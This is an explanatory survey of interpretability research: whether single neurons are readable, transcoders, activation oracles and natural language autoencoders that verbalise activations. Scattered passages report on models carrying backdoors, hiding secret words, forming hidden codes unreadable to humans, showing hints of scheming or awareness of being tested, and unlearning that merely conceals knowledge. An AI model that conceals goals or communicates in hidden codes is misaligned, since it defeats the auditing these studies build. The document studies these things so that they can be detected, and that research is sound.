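This is good evidence about one family of image classifiers, although "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgement. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found the opposite in AlexNet, another image classifier. The researchers compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components explained more of the network's function, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. But AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute its messy neurons to its architecture too.

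### The two poles of a neuron

The plainest kind of neuron computes one weighted sum and sets negative results to zero. Many current language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and combines them:

- Gate: g = (gate weights) · x
- Up: u = (up weights) · x
- Activation: a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))
- Contribution to the residual stream: a × w

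Each neuron has its own arrow w, which stays fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero. A neuron therefore does very little unless its gate is open. When it is open, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its arrow.

| Gate g | Up u | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
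| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds 5.7w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts 5.7w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | almost none |

The two signs of the activation are the neuron's poles. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u, which equals ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)². It is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore give each pole one input direction, using the sum of the two sets of weights for the positive pole and their difference for the negative. These directions are nearly perpendicular, so the two poles can respond to quite different things. Treating the poles as one unit may make the neuron look polysemantic when it is two simpler units.

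From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Some earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had often tested the output of a feedforward layer, after its second grid of weights has mixed the neurons together. Each of these mixed numbers, like a single entry of the residual stream, needn't mean anything on its own. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, tested the neurons before the mixing.

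Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the neurons with the largest contributions, and set all the others to their average values. They then calculated:

faithfulness = (P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none)

P is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The three versions of P are its values for the circuit alone, for the model with no working neurons, and for the whole model. If these are 4.8, 1 and 5, the faithfulness is 0.95.

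Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs. Sparse autoencoder features still had a small advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers switched to a more accurate way of estimating contributions. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness. The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Steering these neurons changed the model's answer.

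Setting the other neurons to their averages is a fairly lenient test. The circuit for "The princess lost" also looked sufficient until Goodfire's researchers searched for the most damaging way to restore the parts they had left out.

To find out what transcoders offer that neurons don't, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 openly available transcoders. Many of the learned features were copies of neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They were active so often that they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity there. They were also the only features for which the transcoder reacted to small changes in its input as the original layer did. Copies were much rarer in early layers.

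The researchers also built a substitute model that kept only the most active neurons. It performed poorly on its own, but after they trained one extra matrix of weights to correct its output, its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than a transcoder's were. It still reconstructed the activations less accurately than the transcoder did, so much of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to have little effect on the model's output.

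Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For about 76% of them, the passage that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons the figure was close to zero, although it reached 20% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons. A network with no neuron for a phrase may still represent it through several neurons together, and reading them one at a time would miss it.

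### Goodfire's tests on a larger model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata is a co-author. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a feedforward layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Another block, the shared expert, runs for every token.

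They reasoned that reading individual neurons could fail for three reasons, and they tested each one. The units that matter might be directions or groups of neurons, each neuron might have too many uses for a short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict anything.

For the first, they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts at every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, the probability of the correct token fell by a little under 6% on average. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The average can hide a few tokens on which the model does much worse, but most weak activations evidently matter little for ordinary prediction.

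Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's uses by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later parts of the network used its output, then grouping similar cases into "modes". This improves on looking only at the text that activates a neuron, since two passages with nothing obvious in common may activate it for the same purpose. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

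AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote the descriptions. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because almost any hint about the topic helps. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. When activations were strong, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the description only sounded right.

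### What a neuron adds to the stream

For a given sign of its activation, a neuron always adds a vector in the same direction, and only the vector's length varies. It therefore can't add "cat" on one occasion and "car" on another. If it is active in both cases, its vector contains either both concepts or something useful in both cases.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, used this fact to reconsider the old objections. They studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. To put the arrows into words, they used the J-lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

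One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic by the usual method of examining the text that activates it, and an automated description of when it is active did not mention John. Its gate is open only for negative activations, so the neuron acts by subtracting its output vector. A researcher who looked only at the vector's positive direction would miss what the neuron does.

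Shone and Dunlap also addressed the worry that each layer might use its own code, so that an output from layer 10 would mean something else in layer 20. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. A third objection was that networks spread each fact over many neurons. The researchers confirmed that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

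These results don't show that 99% of neurons have only one use. The "John" neuron has at least two, and it passes because both have the same effect on the output. This seems the right standard for a researcher who wants to know what a neuron does, but the range of inputs still matters to one who wants to know when the neuron will do it.

### Detection, steering and auditing

Using neurons requires no additional training or labelled examples, so they would be a safety tool that is easy to set up if they worked well enough. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this on open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons for a task by having a Claude agent or a simple similarity search compare what activated each neuron, its automated description and its J-lens reading.

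The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is probably still the better choice when a developer has good examples of a known danger. Neurons look more useful for dangers nobody has collected examples of.

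Auditing is such a case, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, can leave a hidden behaviour in the model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the models they tested had backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off the behaviour, and others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. Fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights.

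Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in public models trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped the researchers see how. In the methods that generalised, the mechanism resembled a backdoor. This matters to anyone who releases a model's weights, since other people might be able to recover the hidden knowledge.

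### How many neurons one would have to read

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep at each token when allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many.

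| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This finding doesn't contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable, because nobody in the study tried to read them. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately. But the finding does show how many neurons would have to be read. If even 1% of the 286,000 neurons per token contributed two unrelated concepts at once, there would be nearly 3,000 such neurons on every token. Explaining one behaviour should take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions, but Arora and colleagues still needed about 200 for the choice between a singular and a plural verb.

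inneratom-ai also questions how far the Goodfire result depends on the design of the model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. If one counts its neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%. The router may also make neurons look tidier than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. The group has not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

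A list of readable neurons also does not yet explain what those neurons do together. Earlier researchers found sets of neurons that implement rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting whether a number falls in a certain range. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. If a few such groups account for much of what a model does, the amount of reading would be less of a problem. So far, people have used neurons to explain mostly simple behaviours, such as verb agreement and recalling a capital city.

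### Weak activations and unusual text

Cammarata acknowledges that whether a neuron counts as representing one concept depends on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active for MAGA hats and for people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines. Most readers would accept these as related, but they would probably disagree about how loosely related something can be and still count as the same concept. Cammarata thinks no single score for a network's "cleanliness" is very important, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

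Sometimes a neuron appears to have unrelated functions because of the tool used to measure it. The tool used on the Titanic neuron covered only the text before a token, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the threshold by testing how easily a judge could tell apart the passages that activate different units. For the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse, and the weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. Despite their titles, the two sides therefore agree that neurons are readable when strongly active and often polysemantic otherwise. They disagree about whether the weaker activations matter. In Goodfire's test, the weaker activations had little effect on average loss, but a rare dangerous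 behaviour would hardly affect average loss either.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses a similar point about the choice of text. The purpose of interpretability was to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour, so it is not enough for descriptions to work on familiar documents. The post suggests trying gibberish, odd tokens known to make models misbehave, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also suggests patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. An explanation should be more informative than simply reading the prompt. This seems a fair demand, and the experiments would not be hard to run.

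### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, she expects something like superposition in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. Her claim is about well-trained networks near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

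The residual stream has to compress information much more than the neurons do, because it carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the earlier example of 28,000 stored features, the typical interference with 100 of them active was 0.16. If the neurons also stored features in overlapping directions and added an equal amount of interference, the total would be about 0.22, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The number of absent features that read as present would then rise from about 20 to about 330. A network could use some of its neurons to correct such errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile.

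Her last reason comes from Goodfire's work on decomposing weights, which found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the feedforward layers. If the network were packing extra features into its neurons, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. The model studied had only four layers, so this is weaker evidence than the argument about noise.

A language model could know more facts than it has neurons if facts share neurons, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest. The "John" neuron helps with both the password program and the Gospel, and other neurons must distinguish the two. A thousand neurons form almost 500,000 pairs, so a network can store many facts as combinations of neurons while each neuron still has a readable meaning.

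If Linsefors is right, reading neurons directly and training dictionaries are suited to different parts of a network. Researchers could read what each feedforward layer computes from its neurons, but they would still need learned features or some other method to read what the residual stream holds at a given moment. They would also need another way to explain attention, which doesn't use these neurons.

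## The case for training language models to describe activations

Another way to read the residual stream is to give an activation to a language model and train that model to describe it. Nobody has to list the network's parts first, and the output is ordinary prose instead of features that someone has to label.

Researchers put the activation where a token's list of numbers would normally go, and the model processes it as if it were a word in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this without first training the model to describe activations, it produced nonsense, because its earlier training had never included a middle-layer activation in that position. But training a model to describe activations requires examples, and nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions.

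### Questions with known answers

One solution is to use activations that researchers already know something about. *LatentQA* introduced a dataset of this kind. Researchers give a model a prompt that sets some property of the conversation, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and record the activations. A second model then learns to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes the prompts, the questions and the answers.

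*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended the training to about a million examples. It added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, from seven existing datasets, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no labelling, because the text contains the answer.

The researchers called the resulting model an activation oracle and tested it on models fine-tuned to play the word game Taboo, each of which gives hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals, even though it had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only about 10 GPU-hours.

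The weakness of this approach is that all the training answers come from text the researchers can see. They don't know the answers to the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model is hiding something, so they can't include those questions in training and have to hope that the skill carries over to them.

In the tests in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 49.4% of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague or generic, and others were wrong in odd ways. When a model was counting the ways to arrange some plates, for example, the oracle's answer mentioned the letters in "BANANA". Karvonen and colleagues had also noticed that oracles often guess wrong, since nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt.

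The wording of a question can also suggest its answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents its user as a Russian speaker, "yes" is a plausible reply whatever the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift the scores of their own oracles by 10%.

### Translating there and back

Natural language autoencoders are trained without known answers. The post *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, which describes a closely related method, compares the idea to translating a sentence into another language and back, which should give roughly the original sentence. In an autoencoder, one model turns an activation into English and another turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original activation.

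The first model, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It writes a description of four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from and receives only the description. To estimate the original activation, the researchers take the reconstructor's activation at the last token, multiply it by a learned matrix and add learned constants.

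For an activation h and an estimate ĥ, both models train to reduce the same loss:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. To make the loss easier to interpret, they compare it with the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always returns the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

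Take two activations with two dimensions each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.14, so the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. This figure measures how closely lists of numbers match. It does not mean that 72% of the claims in the descriptions are true.

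### How the training works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start because unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense. They cut a text at a random point, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This training alone brings the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

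Opus 4.5 never sees the activation. Its instructions are to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point, and the researchers admit that this "leads the witness". So when a description sounds like a report of somebody's thoughts, the style comes from Opus 4.5's guesses about another model and is not evidence of anything.

Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation. The verbalizer needs it because a description is a series of separate word choices, and the error can't flow back through them the way it flows through multiplication and addition. For the open models, each step works roughly like this:

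1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each one into an estimate. A smaller error earns the description a higher reward.
3. The training process makes the descriptions that did better than the others more likely, and the rest less likely.
4. The reconstructor is adjusted separately, by ordinary regression, to bring its estimates closer to the activation.

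For example, if three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. An extra penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned in the warm start. Without a warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions were improving, because the loss does not require readable English.

For three Claude models, this training raised the fraction of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each tenfold increase in the number of training steps added about the same amount. Training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

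The descriptions also became more informative, but sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The verbalizer evidently had most of that accuracy after the warm start, when it had learned only to imitate summaries. The researchers point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests. The tests are therefore useful for comparing versions of an autoencoder, but not for establishing whether an autoencoder is needed.

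### Acting on a description

Editing a description is a more direct test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. They took the description of the activation at the line break and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference between them, Δ, to steer the model:

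h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. When it was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the intended change worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

One weakness of this experiment is that the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than when they steered in a random direction,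 although the edit did not mention any particular number.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a weaker reading, that the steering may carry the content of the edit, so that the model reacts as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This objection seems right, and Chalmers describes the same gap between finding a proposition and finding an attitude towards it. The effect is also fragile, as the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through the public version of Opus 4.6.

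The most persuasive case began when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, and nobody understood why. In one conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the model replied in it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language the model switched to early on and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

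The model seemed fixated on its users' "real" native language, so the researchers suspected that someone had translated prompts into English for training but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An engineer might have suspected the data anyway, but the descriptions pointed to a specific kind of error, which the search could have failed to find. Someone using an oracle probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the model believed its English-speaking user was secretly Russian.

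In another case, someone had rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. Anthropic's researchers have also used the method to look for a hidden objective and unspoken awareness of being tested, but findings of that kind are harder to confirm.

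### The right theme with the wrong details

All these cases needed independent checks, because the descriptions contain many confabulations. In a typical example, the description of an activation from a text on Korean history mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that most false claims were related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

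The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though false claims should make the activation harder to rebuild. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a likely reason. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a publicly available autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a check the measure detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, while hiding the content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mostly on the gist.

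Suppose the theme of a text accounts for 70% of the variation in activations and the names in it account for 2%. A description with the right theme and no names can score 0.70, and adding every name correctly would raise the score only to 0.72. If the verbalizer often gets names wrong, the reconstructor can learn to ignore them, and then a made-up name doesn't lower the score.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried rewarding accuracy directly. They had a language model compare each description with the text and its likely continuations, and added the model's score to the reward. Doing this for the last 50 steps of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, and most other test results held up.

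Using the same kind of reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. One text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The one trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but not very useful.

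In the successful version, the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. The reward can therefore make a description more accurate about the text but no more accurate about the model's inner state, which is what an auditor wants to know about.

More training does not reliably help either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got steadily worse as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 500 steps, and every test score improved a lot in the first 100. After that, the descriptions got worse at conveying when a book was written and how the model solved a maths problem, although the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suspect that the descriptions lose information useful to an auditor and gain information that does more to rebuild the activation. If so, the fraction of variance explained is a poor guide to when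 to stop training.

### Checks for hidden codes

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that helps the reconstructor but means nothing to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by shuffling the passages in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Each change reduced the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against codes that depend on word order, punctuation or a choice between synonyms.

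Successful reconstruction from a translated description is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements. For example, a verbalizer might write "the gate was blue" whenever a merchant in the story is angry. A French translation would still include the statement about the gate, so the reconstructor could still decode the merchant's anger.

Dingeto found codes of roughly this kind in small models trained on template-based stories, where he knew the true content of every activation. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. He exposed them by swapping in a reconstructor that he had trained separately. Changing the coded statements damaged the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the new one. Changing true statements still damaged the reconstruction, so the drop did not simply reflect a worse reconstructor.

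The models in this experiment were tiny, and nobody knows whether large ones do the same. In Anthropic's tests, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is somewhat reassuring. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. This may have a harmless explanation, since the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the text is about Korean history. Swapping reconstructors would be a good way to test this.

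### Do descriptions reveal more than the text?

An accurate description can still be useless if the verbalizer merely recovers the text from the activation and comments on it, since an auditor would do better to read the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, before natural language autoencoders appeared. They use "privileged information" to mean information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

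The researchers first repeated a test that earlier researchers had used as evidence for such methods, with questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the LatentQA data, answered 64% correctly from activations. The same model without that training also scored 64% when it read the text. A second model, Ministral, scored 68% from the text and 61% from activations. The researchers could also rebuild the text from the activations and answer most of the questions about as well from the rebuilt version.

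They then trained a model on facts about invented people and tried to recover those facts with a verbalizer that had not been trained on them. When both the people and their attributes were entirely made up, accuracy was zero. In the reverse experiment, only the verbalizer had been trained on the facts, yet it still gave the right answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers must be luck, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the higher figures suggest that the verbalizer was using facts from its own training.

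Later work shows the objection does not hold in general. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people, using prompts that contained only the person's name. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for open models without the training. These scores are low, but Li and colleagues had reached only 25% on a related dataset with simple probes trained for the task. The wider range of training tasks probably explains the better results, at least for the open models.

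The Taboo models provide stronger evidence, because the secret word is in neither the text nor the verbalizer's training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers twelve models that had learned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, yet their descriptions included the secret word at 14–27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned one and had a verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models tested.

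Bazzani and Mossing found that the word came up most often at the token that opens the Taboo model's reply, before the reply contains any hints. A verbalizer might guess the word from hints later in the reply, but at that point it probably couldn't get the word from the text.

Bazzani and Mossing also asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author, using either the text or descriptions of its own activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions, which suggests that its activations contained information it could not report when asked about the text.

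Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better than Qwen by reading the text alone, so the information was in the text for a strong enough model to find. This makes descriptions less valuable for auditing weak models, since a strong model can read the same text. For the strongest models, however, no stronger model is available to do this.

The objection is still a fair warning about any single answer. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, the researchers gave a model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact, and selected passages of reasoning that were identical in both versions. If the oracle were reading the model's state, its answers should often have differed between the two versions, but they were the same in 53 of 54 cases. Yet when the researchers steered the model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before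 it was visible in the model's writing.

### From describing a state to explaining a behaviour

Information that isn't in the text may still not explain why a model behaves as it does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this with odd behaviours that models showed in ordinary use. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma misread the code in only 1 of 30 attempts.

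They then gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions, and neither did replacing the language model with either of two others. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions included a causal link between the two only 0.6% of the time.

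This is perhaps unsurprising for a method that describes one activation at a time, from a single layer. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions. These additions improved most of its scores but did not help it tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

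Running the method over a whole transcript also takes a lot of compute, because describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Averaging neighbouring activations reduces the number of descriptions, and Bazzani and Mossing found that this can even help when the relevant information is spread over a passage, as when a model invents a record. But it made the secret Taboo words harder to recover, because they show up mainly at one token. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tell in advance whether averaging will help.

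## The case that understanding will remain partial

All the methods described so far leave much of a network unexplained. Attribution graphs contain error nodes, which stand for computation the method can't explain. Neurons are easy to interpret mainly when they are strongly active, and generated descriptions mix true claims with false ones. Supporters of a complete account expect to close these gaps, but many researchers doubt they will close soon, or at all. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have responded by using partial understanding for practical purposes. A few critics go further and argue that the field was looking for the wrong thing.

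### Why Google DeepMind changed course

For years, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but by December 2025 it had dropped that goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) and tries the simplest method that might solve it. It changed its approach partly because models have become more interesting to study. Some now show hints of scheming or recognise when they are being tested, which researchers could previously only speculate about. Nanda and his colleagues were also disappointed with the progress that they and others had made in reverse-engineering.

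People who expect understanding to remain partial point to several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders still have a significant reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. Larger autoencoders pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error isn't just noise from superposition. Networks also compensate for damage, so disabling a part can understate its contribution. If a part adds 3 points to an answer's score, and other parts make up 2 of them when researchers disable it, the experiment shows an effect of only 1.

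Long chains of reasoning are another obstacle. A circuit describes how a network computes one token, but an agent may produce thousands of tokens, with a random draw at each one. Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), notes that these draws are awkward for methods that trace an effect back to its cause. Rerunning the model from an earlier step doesn't solve the problem, because the new reasoning often differs completely from the original.

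Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think researchers have succeeded by studying the legible structure but have made little progress on the tail. If so, a method could explain many behaviours well and still never come close to a complete account of the network.

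### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

The team also blames the way it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by their reconstruction error at a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody could say how useful that was if it didn't reach zero. The researchers now recommend "proxy tasks", practical tests on today's models that stand in for a problem they expect in future ones.

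One such test concerned probes. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable features to learn fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar text.

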